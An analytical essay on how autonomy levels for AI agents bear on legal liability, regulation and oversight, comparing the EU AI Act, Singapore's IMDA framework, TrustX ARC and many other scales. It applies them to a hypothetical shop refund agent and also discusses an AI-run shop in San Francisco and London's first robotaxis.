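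London's first commercial robotaxi service shows that legal responsibility for the same driving software depends on the licence it operates under. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Uber and the self-driving company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026. Their cars have private hire licences, so a licensed driver must sit ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the whole journey, even while software drives. A permit scheme for trials without a driver had been open since 15 May, but no operator had completed even its first stage in London. The companies may have had good reasons for taking the older route, and the trained driver has a practical role as well as a legal one.

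The category also affects anyone the car injures. In *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), the law firm Anthony Gold doubts that the insurer's automatic duty to pay under the 2018 Act applies when a person must monitor the car. An injured passenger might then have to prove negligence, so a safety driver could make it harder to claim compensation even while making the ride safer.

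The 2024 Act mainly restricts labels that overstate autonomy. It makes it an offence to market driver assistance as self-driving, because drivers might stop paying attention. An agent developer trying to avoid liability would instead understate autonomy by calling a nearly unsupervised agent an "assistant". This is harder to do with cars because someone must sit in the driver's seat, whereas a company can run a "supervised" agent with nobody at the screen.

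Courts should therefore consider what the person could have done, given what information they had, how long they had to read it, and whether they could stop the call. The version of the refund agent that asks for approval before every click would give an employee 2.4 seconds for each decision. Even if "supervisor" is that employee's accurate job title, it is a poor reason to hold them responsible for the loss.

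### A shop that an agent runs

In April 2026, the start-up Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave the agent $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. The founders signed the lease themselves, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. The agent could then make further commitments. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a page in the agent's voice, says the agent controls a bank account, procurement, email and hiring, among other things, and mentions consignment deals with local artists.

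The agent posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants and hired staff. KTVU reports that it also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. One of the products was candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

Suppose the agent emails a supplier and orders 500 candles at $10 each when the shop needs 50. The supplier delivers them and wants $5,000. If a human buyer had placed the order, agency law would probably bind the company to it, because a person can commit an employer to a contract if the employer gave them authority to do so or led the supplier to believe it had.

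An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be an agent in this legal sense or pay the supplier itself. Andon Labs would probably still owe the $5,000, because California's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognises contracts that a company's software makes without anyone at the company reviewing them. A private instruction to spend no more than $1,000 might not help, because the supplier couldn't have known about it.

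The agent can pay out no more than $100,000, but it could still commit the company to spending more, for example by ordering goods on credit from 30 suppliers or hiring more staff than the shop can afford. The company could reduce this risk by telling suppliers that orders above a certain amount need a founder's signature, or by having the email system hold such orders until a founder approves them.

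A liability scale would change little here. It is meant to assign responsibility for harm, while the supplier's claim rests on a contract. Andon Labs is also the developer, deployer and user, so moving responsibility from user to developer would leave it with the same company, unless Andon Labs had a claim against the maker of the underlying model. Staff can't rely on the agent to pay their wages either, and Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs built in protections for them.

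### The law in December 2026

None of the laws discussed here assigns liability by an AI agent's autonomy level. The British model is also incomplete. The government can't authorise any self-driving car until its statement of safety principles takes effect. It published a draft in June 2026, and techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* noted in October that Parliament still had to approve the final version. According to Anthony Gold, the government plans to have all the regulations in place in late 2027. Until the government authorises a car, nobody can be a user-in-charge, so there is no evidence yet of how well the shift in responsibility works.

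Soder and colleagues note that US law has traditionally shielded software from tort claims, but that agents could face such claims because they can cause direct financial or physical harm. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that tort law needs specific refinements rather than an overhaul. One refinement would be to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a faulty part in a machine.

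The EU has made the largest change. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must adopt it in national law by that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The revised directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, so a person harmed by a defective agent can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. A company that substantially modifies a product can take on the manufacturer's liability. A shop that gave its agent powerful new tools might therefore count as a manufacturer, though lawyers will probably dispute how large a change has to be.

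The directive will rarely help with wrong refunds or unwanted purchases. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. A family whose agent erased their photos might have a claim. Neither the refund shop nor the consumer with ten coats has one, because both have lost only money, and the shop is also a company. Contracts and national negligence law will decide most of these cases. Before the shop deploys its agent, it should agree with the developer on who pays for wrong refunds that nobody approved, and which records the developer must keep to show how they happened.

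## Autonomy levels in regulation, official guidance and audits

A regulator could use autonomy levels to require more of a company before it switches on a more autonomous agent, whereas contracts and liability law settle who pays after a refund has gone wrong. Few official texts set such requirements. Some mention autonomy without defining levels, and others define levels but attach no duties to them. In most of these texts, the company that builds or deploys the system chooses the level.

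### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that can operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but it doesn't list any levels. Its recitals explain that this means some independence from human involvement. The phrase therefore sets a minimum, which the refund agent meets whether an employee approves every refund or none. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* objects that the Act fails to consider agents because lawmakers wrote it before agents became common. The timing explains why the Act has no rules specifically for agents, but its definition is broad enough to include them.

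Most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is for. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants. An agent that ranks applicants and leaves every decision to a manager is on that list, while a refund agent that pays customers without human approval almost certainly isn't, so the more closely supervised agent is subject to heavier duties.

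Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the context and the system's "level of autonomy". But the Act doesn't state how much oversight each level requires, so the provider has to work that out. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider also checks its own compliance.

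Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require approval before each action. The exception is software that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. With some exemptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery. There is therefore no record yet of how providers match oversight to autonomy to comply.

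### Definitions from NIST and the OECD

In 2005, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined a fully autonomous unmanned vehicle as one that carries out its assigned mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention. By that definition, the refund agent could be fully autonomous for refunds of up to €100 even if an employee handled the larger ones. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* uses the term in nearly the opposite way, for systems that write and run code beyond the constraints people set.

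Unlike the driving levels, NIST's framework for unmanned vehicles rated the difficulty of the mission and of the environment separately from how much the vehicle depended on people. NIST's current work on agents focuses on security, identity and common technical standards rather than a new autonomy scale.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines AI systems in much the same terms as the EU and also notes that their autonomy varies. Its *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) collects the most common features in existing definitions of agents and compares them with the OECD's definition of AI systems. As a working paper, it imposes no duties.

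Lassiter and Bent reproduce four levels of "action autonomy" from the OECD's papers:

- **None:** The system recommends, and a person decides whether to act.
- **Low:** The system suggests an action and proceeds only if a person approves.
- **Medium:** The system acts unless a person steps in to stop it.
- **High:** The system acts entirely without human involvement.

The last two levels separate cases that the trading scale groups at A3. If employees watch the refund totals until they go home at six, the agent has medium autonomy until then and high autonomy afterwards, even though its software and limits stay the same.

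### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's guidance is far more specific about agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises companies that deploy them. It describes four degrees of human involvement, adapted from Feng and colleagues' five roles but without the consultant:

- **Agent proposes, human operates:** A person approves every action.
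- **Agent and human collaborate:** A person approves significant steps, such as a payment, and can take over at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves:** A person approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount, or deals with failures.
- **Agent operates, human observes:** Nobody approves anything, though someone may audit the actions later.

The company chooses the agent's degree of autonomy, and no degree triggers a fixed duty. IMDA treats autonomy as one of five factors that affect how likely an error is, alongside the complexity of the task and of the system. Five other factors affect how severe the error would be, including whether anyone can reverse the action and whether the agent can access sensitive data.

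IMDA's advice on access is stricter than its advice on autonomy. An agent should have only the tools and data its task requires, and software should block everything else. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person or department responsible for it. Its permissions should generally expire and should not be transferable. They should not exceed those of the person who grants them, so an employee who may refund up to €50 couldn't authorise the agent to refund €100.

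IMDA tells companies to define checkpoints for approving sensitive actions. Its examples include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has chosen to check. It counts payments and outgoing messages as irreversible, so by these examples the refund agent would need approval for every refund and email. But IMDA also calls continuous oversight of every workflow impractical at scale, and its third degree allows small payments without approval. The examples are therefore a poor guide for a shop that sends many small refunds.

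The checkpoint for unusual behaviour is more useful. One of IMDA's examples is an agent that accesses a system outside its scope of work, so the refund agent would have to ask before it first used the small courier's tracking API, even though that call only reads data.

Dayos, one of the companies in the framework, sells software for automating office work. It scores each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The score determines how much autonomy the agent has. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

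Dayos considers everything in the first group fully reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. But that group includes password resets and access requests. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset locks the impostor out but can't take back anything they have already read.

The drug company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on their permissions, data and human oversight, and uses the level to set how much scrutiny each agent gets. Agents at the lowest levels go through a light procedure, those at the middle levels go through an impact assessment, and those at higher levels go to the company's software architects for review and, where appropriate, testing. Agents at the highest levels also need software that enforces the company's rules while they run. MSD's scheme comes closest to what a regulator would do with levels, but its levels reflect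 permissions and data as well as autonomy.

### Rating 30 products from the outside

In these schemes, companies mostly rate their own systems. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, outside researchers rated 30 products on Feng and colleagues' five levels, using public documents and correspondence with the developers. They didn't run their own tests.

| Type of product | Number | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with agent features | 12 | L1–L3 |
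| Browser agents | 5 | L4–L5 |
| Business platforms for building agents | 13 | L1–L2 while a customer designs the agent, L3–L5 once it runs |

The index found 13 products with what it calls frontier levels of autonomy, of which only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. The index attaches no duty to any level, but a regulator could use a list like this to decide which developers to question first. The ratings are less useful to a customer, because a business platform that runs anywhere from L3 to L5 might consult its user throughout or never, and public documents can't show which setting a particular customer has chosen.

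### Scoring the refund agent with TrustX ARC

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in July 2026, recommends controls for each of three risk tiers. A company uses it to assign its own agents to a tier. Feng and colleagues' L1 and L2 count as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium and L5 as high. The company also scores each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy.

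The table scores three versions of the refund agent. The first only drafts replies and refunds for an employee. The second sends each refund and email after approval. The third sends emails and refunds of up to €100 without approval, while employees watch the totals and approve larger refunds.

| Dimension | Drafts only (A1) | Acts after approval (A2) | Acts alone within limits (A3) |
|---|---|---|---|
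| Autonomy | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Decision scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling (how errors build up over time) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Action authority | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| System reach | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Blast radius (how many people an error could harm) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Persistence (memory) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Control over other agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk (harm from combining data) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
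| Data egress paths (ways data can leave) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **14** | **25** | **26** |
| **Average** | **1.17** | **2.08** | **2.17** |
| **Tier** | **2, medium** | **3, high** | **3, high** |

The second and third versions score 3 for action authority because they carry out transactions, and 3 for system reach because the payment provider is an outside company. They deal with the public, and nobody can recall their emails. Some of these scores are debatable. If the shop treated customers' addresses as regulated data, data sensitivity would rise to 3, and even the version that only writes drafts would be high-risk.

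An agent that scores 3 on any dimension goes in the top tier. The shop's agent is therefore in that tier whether employees approve every refund or only those above €100, so the shop has no reason under the framework to keep the approval step. Both versions are at L4 for the user's role, which counts as medium risk, but their 3s on other dimensions still put them in the top tier.

The averages have no effect on an agent's tier. An agent with a 3 is in Tier 3, an agent whose highest score is 2 is in Tier 2, and an agent with only 1s has an average of 1. The highest score already separates low risk from medium, so the framework is mistaken in describing averaging as a way to do this.

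The framework's stated reason for its rule is that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. This makes sense for an agent that handles medical records. Its top-tier controls look excessive for €60 refunds, since they include outside validation, reporting to regulators and possibly board approval.

An agent's tier also depends heavily on who scores it. In the framework's own example, transaction agents execute purchases and payments but get 1 for action authority, the score for read-only or advisory systems, which keeps them in Tier 2. Under the rubric's wording, they would score 3 and move to Tier 3. The framework acknowledges that scoring is subjective, and two companies with identical refund agents could easily end up in different tiers.

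### Scales for assessors and managers

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a translation of a 2021 German catalogue, gives developers and auditors a long list of points to document. One is the system's autonomy, which the guideline divides into four classes without using a formula: human control, human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop.

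The developer picks a class, explains what it means for that application and justifies the choice. An auditor can then check the reasons against the rest of the file, which includes how users can intervene, what they need to know to do so and who can shut the system down. No class triggers a fixed set of duties, because Poretschkin and colleagues want developers to decide case by case how much autonomy is justifiable.

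*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026), a proposal from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, ties levels to duties much more directly. It suggests six levels modelled on the driving automation scale. Reavis, the alliance's chief executive, presents them for discussion rather than as a finished standard.

| Level | What a person does | Who might authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes every action; the AI only informs | Not specified |
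| 1 | Approves each action | The business owner |
| 2 | Approves a plan or batch, which the AI then carries out | A manager and the security team |
| 3 | Sets boundaries and handles cases outside them | A formal review board |
| 4 | Watches for anomalies and intervenes | Executives, who accept the risk in writing |
| 5 | Gives only strategic oversight | Nobody today, since Reavis considers it unsuitable for companies |

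Level 2 covers a case that the trading scale lacks. An employee could approve a list of 50 refunds with one click, which is quicker than approving each one but makes a bad refund easier to miss. The version that sends small refunds on its own is at level 3, so it would need a review board's permission. Reavis also suggests reviewing level 1 systems once a year and level 4 systems every week.

None of these scales is an accepted standard. They differ in what they ask of a company and in who does the rating.

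| Text | Does it name levels? | What does a higher level trigger? | Who assigns it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | More oversight, for high-risk systems only | The provider, in effect |
| NIST's 2005 definition | Defines full autonomy | Nothing | Whoever applies the definition |
| OECD levels, from Lassiter and Bent | Four | Nothing | Whoever applies them |
| IMDA | Four | No fixed duty; autonomy is one risk factor | The company that deploys the agent |
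| The 2025 AI Agent Index | Five | Nothing | Outside researchers |
| *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* | Five, grouped into three | Possibly a higher risk tier, with more controls | The company itself |
| Poretschkin and colleagues | Four | No fixed duty; every class needs a justification | The developer; an auditor can check it |
| Reavis | Six | More senior approval and more frequent review | The company itself |

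### Capability thresholds

AI developers' own safety frameworks also have levels, but these are based on a model's dangerous capabilities, not on how much it does without human approval. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for capabilities such as breaking into computer systems. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards even if a person approves everything it does. A much weaker model could run the refund agent fully autonomously without coming near any threshold.

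The EU AI Act comes close to confusing how much a model can do alone with how much supervision it gets. The Commission may consider a general-purpose model's "level of autonomy", and the tools it can use, when deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk. The Act lists this under evaluations of the model's capabilities, so it presumably means what the model could do alone. It can't mean supervision, because that depends on each company that uses the model.

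### Should rules use autonomy levels?

Reavis argues that companies, regulators and insurers need a common vocabulary. Today an "AI agent" may be a chatbot that suggests replies or a system that changes live software without asking for approval. An insurer who learns that an agent is at level 3 knows at least that it acts alone within limits, and can ask what those limits are. Kim and colleagues found that people often misunderstand the driving levels, even though these are far better known than any scale for agents, so Reavis is too optimistic in citing them as proof that a shared scale works.

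Levels could also keep duties proportionate. A shop whose agent only drafts emails shouldn't need a review board, and a rule based on levels wouldn't require one. Under Reavis's scheme, a manager would have to convince someone more senior before removing an approval step, which would at least make the decision deliberate.

Companies would usually classify their own systems, which is a serious problem because, as with liability, they would have a reason to report a lower level. Reavis leaves open how an auditor would verify the reported level. A definition can create the same incentive. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proposes defining agentic AI as systems that act "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set". If a law used that wording to set its scope, a company could try to avoid the law by adding an approval step.

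Autonomy labels also become outdated, as happened when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code. The TrustX framework recommends a new assessment after any significant change, but the old tier stays on file until someone does that assessment.

The strongest objection is that a system's autonomy level reveals little about the harm it could do. Poretschkin and colleagues put robot vacuum cleaners and high-frequency trading in the same class, human-out-of-the-loop. They also group spam filters with automated lending decisions that people can overrule afterwards. A law that imposed the same duties on every system in a class would be far too strict for the vacuum cleaner or far too lax for the trading system. Reavis accepts that autonomy alone doesn't determine risk and suggests combining it with what the system can do. The World Economic Forum likewise classifies agents by role, predictability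 and context as well as autonomy.

The AI Act's order therefore seems sensible. A system's use decides whether strict duties apply, and its autonomy then affects how much oversight it needs. But the Act lacks a way to compare different providers' ideas of enough oversight. A regulator could ask providers for a list of the calls a system makes without approval, and the limits on those calls, rather than a single autonomy level. An auditor could test the list by attempting forbidden calls, as IMDA recommends in its advice on deploying OpenClaw, an open-source agent. For the refund agent, one such call would be a €101 refund without approval.

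## Where supervised operation ends: one system under every scale

A list of calls that need no approval describes one deployment precisely. It doesn't explain why two scales can rate that deployment differently, or where supervision stops. To compare the scales, suppose the shop settles on one version of its refund agent:

- It looks up orders, writes emails and sends refunds of up to €200 without approval.
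- An employee approves or rejects each larger refund.
- It may search for a courier's API and call it through a general tool for web requests, but it can't write or run code.
- Software blocks further unapproved refunds once they reach €50,000 in a day.
- Nobody watches it work. Staff read its logs every Friday, and a manager can switch it off at any time.

Suppose also that 50 of its 1,000 daily refunds exceed €200.

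### Scales by share of tasks and by the AI's role

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted the driving levels to AI agents in general. Their levels depend on how many tasks a system can perform and what its principal, the person or group it works for, still has to do. In paraphrase:

- **A.0:** The system acts only as the principal dictates.
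- **A.1:** It performs one task, and the principal directly oversees the rest.
- **A.2:** It performs a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control.
- **A.3:** It performs most tasks but needs the principal for critical decisions.
- **A.4:** It performs all tasks in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in others.
- **A.5:** It performs all tasks without oversight or control.

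The refund agent fits A.3 if large refunds count as critical decisions, and A.4 if "refunds up to €200" counts as a set of circumstances. A.4 seems to fit slightly better, because nobody takes part in the small refunds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate Waymo's self-driving cars A.4.

The share of tasks the agent handles alone depends on what the shop counts. It handles 95% of refunds alone, but only 62.5% when measured by expected loss, because the 50 largest refunds in the earlier review example accounted for €150 of the €400 expected daily loss.

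Lassiter and Bent cite this scale as an example of autonomy evaluations that rely on capability benchmarks, which is only partly fair. The levels describe what a system "can" do, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider how people use it. They put the Go-playing program AlphaGo at A.3, noting that it plays without help but needs people to start and end games and deal with technical problems. Their scale therefore mixes capability with autonomy. If the shop began approving every refund, the agent would be as capable as before, and it isn't clear whether its rating should fall.

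*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) classifies systems by the AI's role instead. At level 0 there is no AI. At level 1 the AI is a tool for small subtasks, at level 2 a consultant that does substantial work when a person calls on it, and at level 3 an equal collaborator. At level 4 it is an expert that leads the work while people give guidance or do subtasks, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. The refund agent is at level 4, since it leads the work and employees only decide on large refunds.

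These roles describe autonomy, and Morris and colleagues list capability separately. More capable systems "unlock" more roles, but designers and users still choose among them. Their estimates of how much capability each role needs don't fit the refund agent well. They expected the expert role to become likely with a general AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults, far more capability than a shop needs for €60 refunds.

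A newer scale, from *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), combines human supervision and capability in one set of levels for AI systems that manage and analyse data. Human supervision ends at L4, and an L5 system also invents new methods. Moving from L4 to L5 therefore requires a more capable system but removes no supervision.

### The ratings

None of the scales in this table is an accepted standard, and the driving levels apply only by analogy.

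| Scale | Rating | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels | 7 up to €200, 5 above | It acts and then informs people, or waits for approval |
| Driving levels | 4 of 0–5 | It works in limited conditions, and a large refund can wait safely if nobody responds |
| Trading scale, from Shajari | A3 up to €200, A2 above | It sends write calls alone within limits |
| Rights-based spectrum, from Darapaneni and colleagues | 4 of 6 | It sends refunds with no person present |
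| Network operations, from Bilal and colleagues | Write-limited planner, 3 of 4 | It makes bounded changes but doesn't keep checking and correcting the results |
| Gartner | Act autonomously, 4 of 4 | People handle exceptions and read logs |
| *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* | Multi-step agent, 4 of 5 | It chooses its next step but writes no code |
| viveksgag | Tool discovery | It may use an API that no developer chose |
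| Feng and colleagues | L4 of 5, approver | People approve some actions |
| ExxonMobil, allowed autonomy | A3 of 5 | A person approves consequential actions, if small refunds don't count |
| ExxonMobil, capability | Probably C3 of 5 | It completes a task that people defined |
| Cihon and colleagues | Middle on all five attributes | It has registered tools, a container with a browser, a limit on rounds, some human input and logs |
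| Soder and colleagues | 4 of 5 | It decides most refunds alone, with sign-off for large ones |
| OECD | High up to €200, low above | Nobody is placed to stop a small refund |
| IMDA | Agent operates, human approves, 3 of 4 | A person approves only payments above a set amount |
| *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* | Medium for autonomy, high risk overall | It is at L4, but it also sends payments and emails |
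| Poretschkin and colleagues | On or out of the loop | The developer chooses and must justify the choice |
| Reavis | 3 of 0–5 | People set boundaries and handle cases outside them |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.4 of A.0–A.5, or A.3 | It handles everything in certain circumstances |
| Morris and colleagues | 4 of 0–5, expert | It leads, and people do a subtask |

### Why the ratings disagree

The agent is at the top of Gartner's scale but one level below the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. Gartner's third level requires a person to approve every action, so a single unapproved refund rules out that level. Feng and colleagues reserve L5 for systems that accept no input except an off-switch, so a single refund that needs approval keeps the agent at L4. Both ratings would be the same whether an employee approved one refund a day or 999.

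Some scales can rate each call separately, so they give two ratings. The OECD's levels accurately rate a €150 refund as high autonomy and a €300 refund as low. "Medium" would be wrong for both because it means the agent acts unless a person steps in.

ExxonMobil's levels leave a gap. If a €150 refund is consequential, the agent doesn't meet the definition of A3, because nobody approves that refund. It doesn't fit A4 either, because A4 is for open-ended jobs and handling refunds isn't one.

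Level names can also mislead. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) has a stage called "supervised autonomy", in which agents do constrained tasks independently while people review the work and handle escalated cases. The refund agent closely fits this description, even though nobody supervises 950 of its refunds until Friday.

A higher autonomy level can mean a more restricted agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers of autonomy, T0 to T4. At T3, the agent handles a whole task but asks for help when it is uncertain or reaches a defined trigger, such as a refund above €200. At T4, it acts within its limits without approval, software blocks everything else, and a person learns of its actions afterwards. If the shop blocked all refunds above €200 instead of having an employee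 approve them, the agent would move up from T3 to T4 but could send less money.

### Four tests of supervision

"Human oversight" can mean four kinds of control, and each can prevent different mistakes.

**Approval before a call takes effect** can prevent the whole loss. The agent needs it for 50 refunds a day.

**Power to change the course of a run** means a person can redirect the agent while it works. For example, an employee could tell an agent to ignore the small courier's "delivered" status and check the warehouse records instead. Nobody can redirect the shop's agent this way. Rejecting a large refund stops that payment, but it doesn't give the agent new instructions.

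**Review afterwards** can only improve later decisions or help the shop recover money. If the courier's API wrongly reports 20 returned €60 coats a day as delivered, the shop can pay out €8,400 in the seven days between reviews.

**An off-switch** stops good refunds along with bad ones, and somebody has to know when to use it. The manager could stop the courier refunds on Monday but would have no reason to until reading the logs on Friday.

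Supervised operation means that a person approves calls or can change the course of the run, so for this agent it ends at €200. The shop supervises 50 refunds a day, and the other 950 are fully autonomous. The weekly review and the off-switch are useful, but they don't make those 950 refunds supervised.

Other definitions place the end of supervised operation at different points. At Feng and colleagues' L5, people still have logs and an off-switch, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.5 excludes all human oversight and control. Morris and colleagues expect a fully autonomous AI to consult people when appropriate, but an L5 agent has no way to consult them. Lassiter and Bent repeat a 2025 claim that fully autonomous agents aren't yet in operation. This may be true of A.5, but Feng and colleagues had already classified Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, as L5.

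### Changing one feature at a time

The next table starts from the same refund agent each time and changes one thing about it.

| Change | Ratings that change | Examples that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| An employee approves every refund and email | Trading scale, A3 to A2; Gartner, 4 to 3; Reavis, 3 to 1 | Feng and colleagues, L4 |
| The limit rises from €200 to €2,000 | None for certain; ExxonMobil's, if a €2,000 refund is consequential | Trading scale, A3; Gartner, 4 |
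| The agent can't search for APIs | viveksgag, tool discovery to tool choice | Trading scale, A3 |
| The agent can write and run any code | Program-flow scale, 4 to 5; Cihon and colleagues' actions score, middle to higher | Feng and colleagues, L4 |
| An employee watches and can redirect it | OECD, high to medium for small refunds; Feng and colleagues, L4 towards L3 | Trading scale, A3; Gartner, 4 |
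| Staff read the logs daily | None | All |
| Software blocks refunds above €200, and nobody approves any | Hsu and colleagues, T3 to T4; Feng and colleagues, L4 to L5 | Trading scale, A3; Gartner, 4 |
| A manager agent assigns the requests and approves large refunds | OECD, low to high for large refunds | Feng and colleagues, L4 |
| The shop installs a better model | Possibly ExxonMobil's capability rating | Trading scale, A3 |

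Raising the limit and reviewing the logs daily hardly affect the ratings, but both matter a great deal to the shop. With the higher limit, one unapproved mistake could cost €2,000 instead of €200. With daily reviews, staff could catch the courier's error after the shop had paid out €1,200 instead of €8,400. Most autonomy scales record whether people are involved, but not how large a mistake they can miss or how soon they find it.

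### Is one number enough?

These results support the objection that a single number hides separate properties. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), much like Feng and colleagues, separates what an agent can reach from how often it pauses for approval. A combined score could rise by one level if the shop connected the courier's API or if it stopped requiring approval for large refunds, but these changes need different safeguards.

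The problem grows when several agents work together. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) argues that people debating coding agents confuse how far one agent may go alone with how well a person can coordinate many agents. Osmani rates these separately, as agency and orchestration. A person who closely directs 20 agents and a person who leaves one agent alone overnight would then get different ratings, even if a single scale could put them at the same level.

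Osmani nevertheless keeps a six-level ladder on which both properties increase together. At the top level, a manager agent assigns work to other agents, and people step in only for exceptions. People at the refund shop already handle most refunds by stepping in only for exceptions, but the shop uses one agent, so it has no obvious place on the ladder.

*Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (Händler, 2023) rates systems of several agents in much more detail, covering 12 aspects of the design under four headings: how the system manages tasks, which agents it includes, how they collaborate, and how they use tools and data. Each aspect gets one of three levels for autonomy and one of three for alignment, which here means how closely the system follows its users' goals. That makes nine combinations for each aspect and 108 in all.

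Suppose the shop splits its agent into three, with one reading complaints, another deciding on refunds, and a third paying them. The division of work might be fixed while the deciding agent freely chooses which courier APIs to consult. Händler's 12 pairs of ratings could show this difference, which a single level for the whole system would hide, but few shop managers would read them all before buying a refund agent.

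Defenders of simple levels have a fair point. The AGI Friday blog post *Levels of Autonomy* argues that such hierarchies help people be specific about what they support or oppose. Reavis wants a common language for agents in general. Zhu and colleagues want one for data agents, and warn that users who misjudge what a system can do may trust bad results.

A common language only works if people use the same scale, though. The refund agent is at level 3 on Reavis's scale and level 4 on both Gartner's and Feng and colleagues', but level 4 is the top level only on Gartner's. A number is still useful inside a company that has defined it and trained its staff to use it. Customers and other non-specialists need a short description too, but they would learn more from a sentence such as "It sends refunds of up to €200 without asking anyone" than from a number.

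### A five-line profile

In their working draft for the financial industry, Hsu and colleagues propose a middle course, a profile that combines an autonomy tier with an agent's operating conditions, its permitted and prohibited actions, and the controls that contain it. Each profile covers one deployed system, including its model version, tools and credentials, and a test must be able to disprove each claim in it. For example, a claim that people approve actions fails if the logs show them accepting requests by reflex.

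A shorter profile of the refund agent could follow the same principle.

| Property | What the profile records | A test that could disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An employee approves refunds above €200, but not smaller refunds or emails | Submit a €201 refund without approval, and check how long employees spend on each request |
| API choice | The agent uses the shop's connected APIs and may find couriers' tracking APIs | Offer it an unfamiliar API that doesn't belong to a courier |
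| Credential scope | It can read orders, send email and send refunds, with at most €50,000 a day unapproved | Use its credential to change an order |
| Reversibility | The shop may recover a refund, but not an email or data sent to a courier | Check how much money the shop recovered from past mistakes |
| Power to intervene | Nobody can redirect a run; a manager can switch the agent off; staff read logs on Fridays | Switch it off in a test system and count the refunds that still go out |

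The profile shows changes that don't show up on most scales. Raising the limit to €2,000 changes the approval line, and reading the logs daily changes the last line. The profile also shows an obvious improvement the shop could make, which is to check the logs more often, because a week is a long time to leave irreversible emails and unvetted courier data unchecked.

API choice is the hardest line to test, since nobody can list the couriers' APIs in advance. Hsu and colleagues face a similar problem with company platforms where staff constantly build new agents and the available tools vary by session. They propose a separate profile for the platform that limits what any session can do. The refund shop could set such a limit by having its host allow only read calls to newly found APIs. It might also require a warehouse scan before any refund for a returned coat.

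For systems of several agents, Hsu and colleagues would also record how the agents are connected, who may delegate what, and how credentials pass between them. If a manager agent took over approving large refunds, the refund agent could stay at L4, but the shop would have to rewrite the line "An employee approves refunds above €200" because it would no longer be true.
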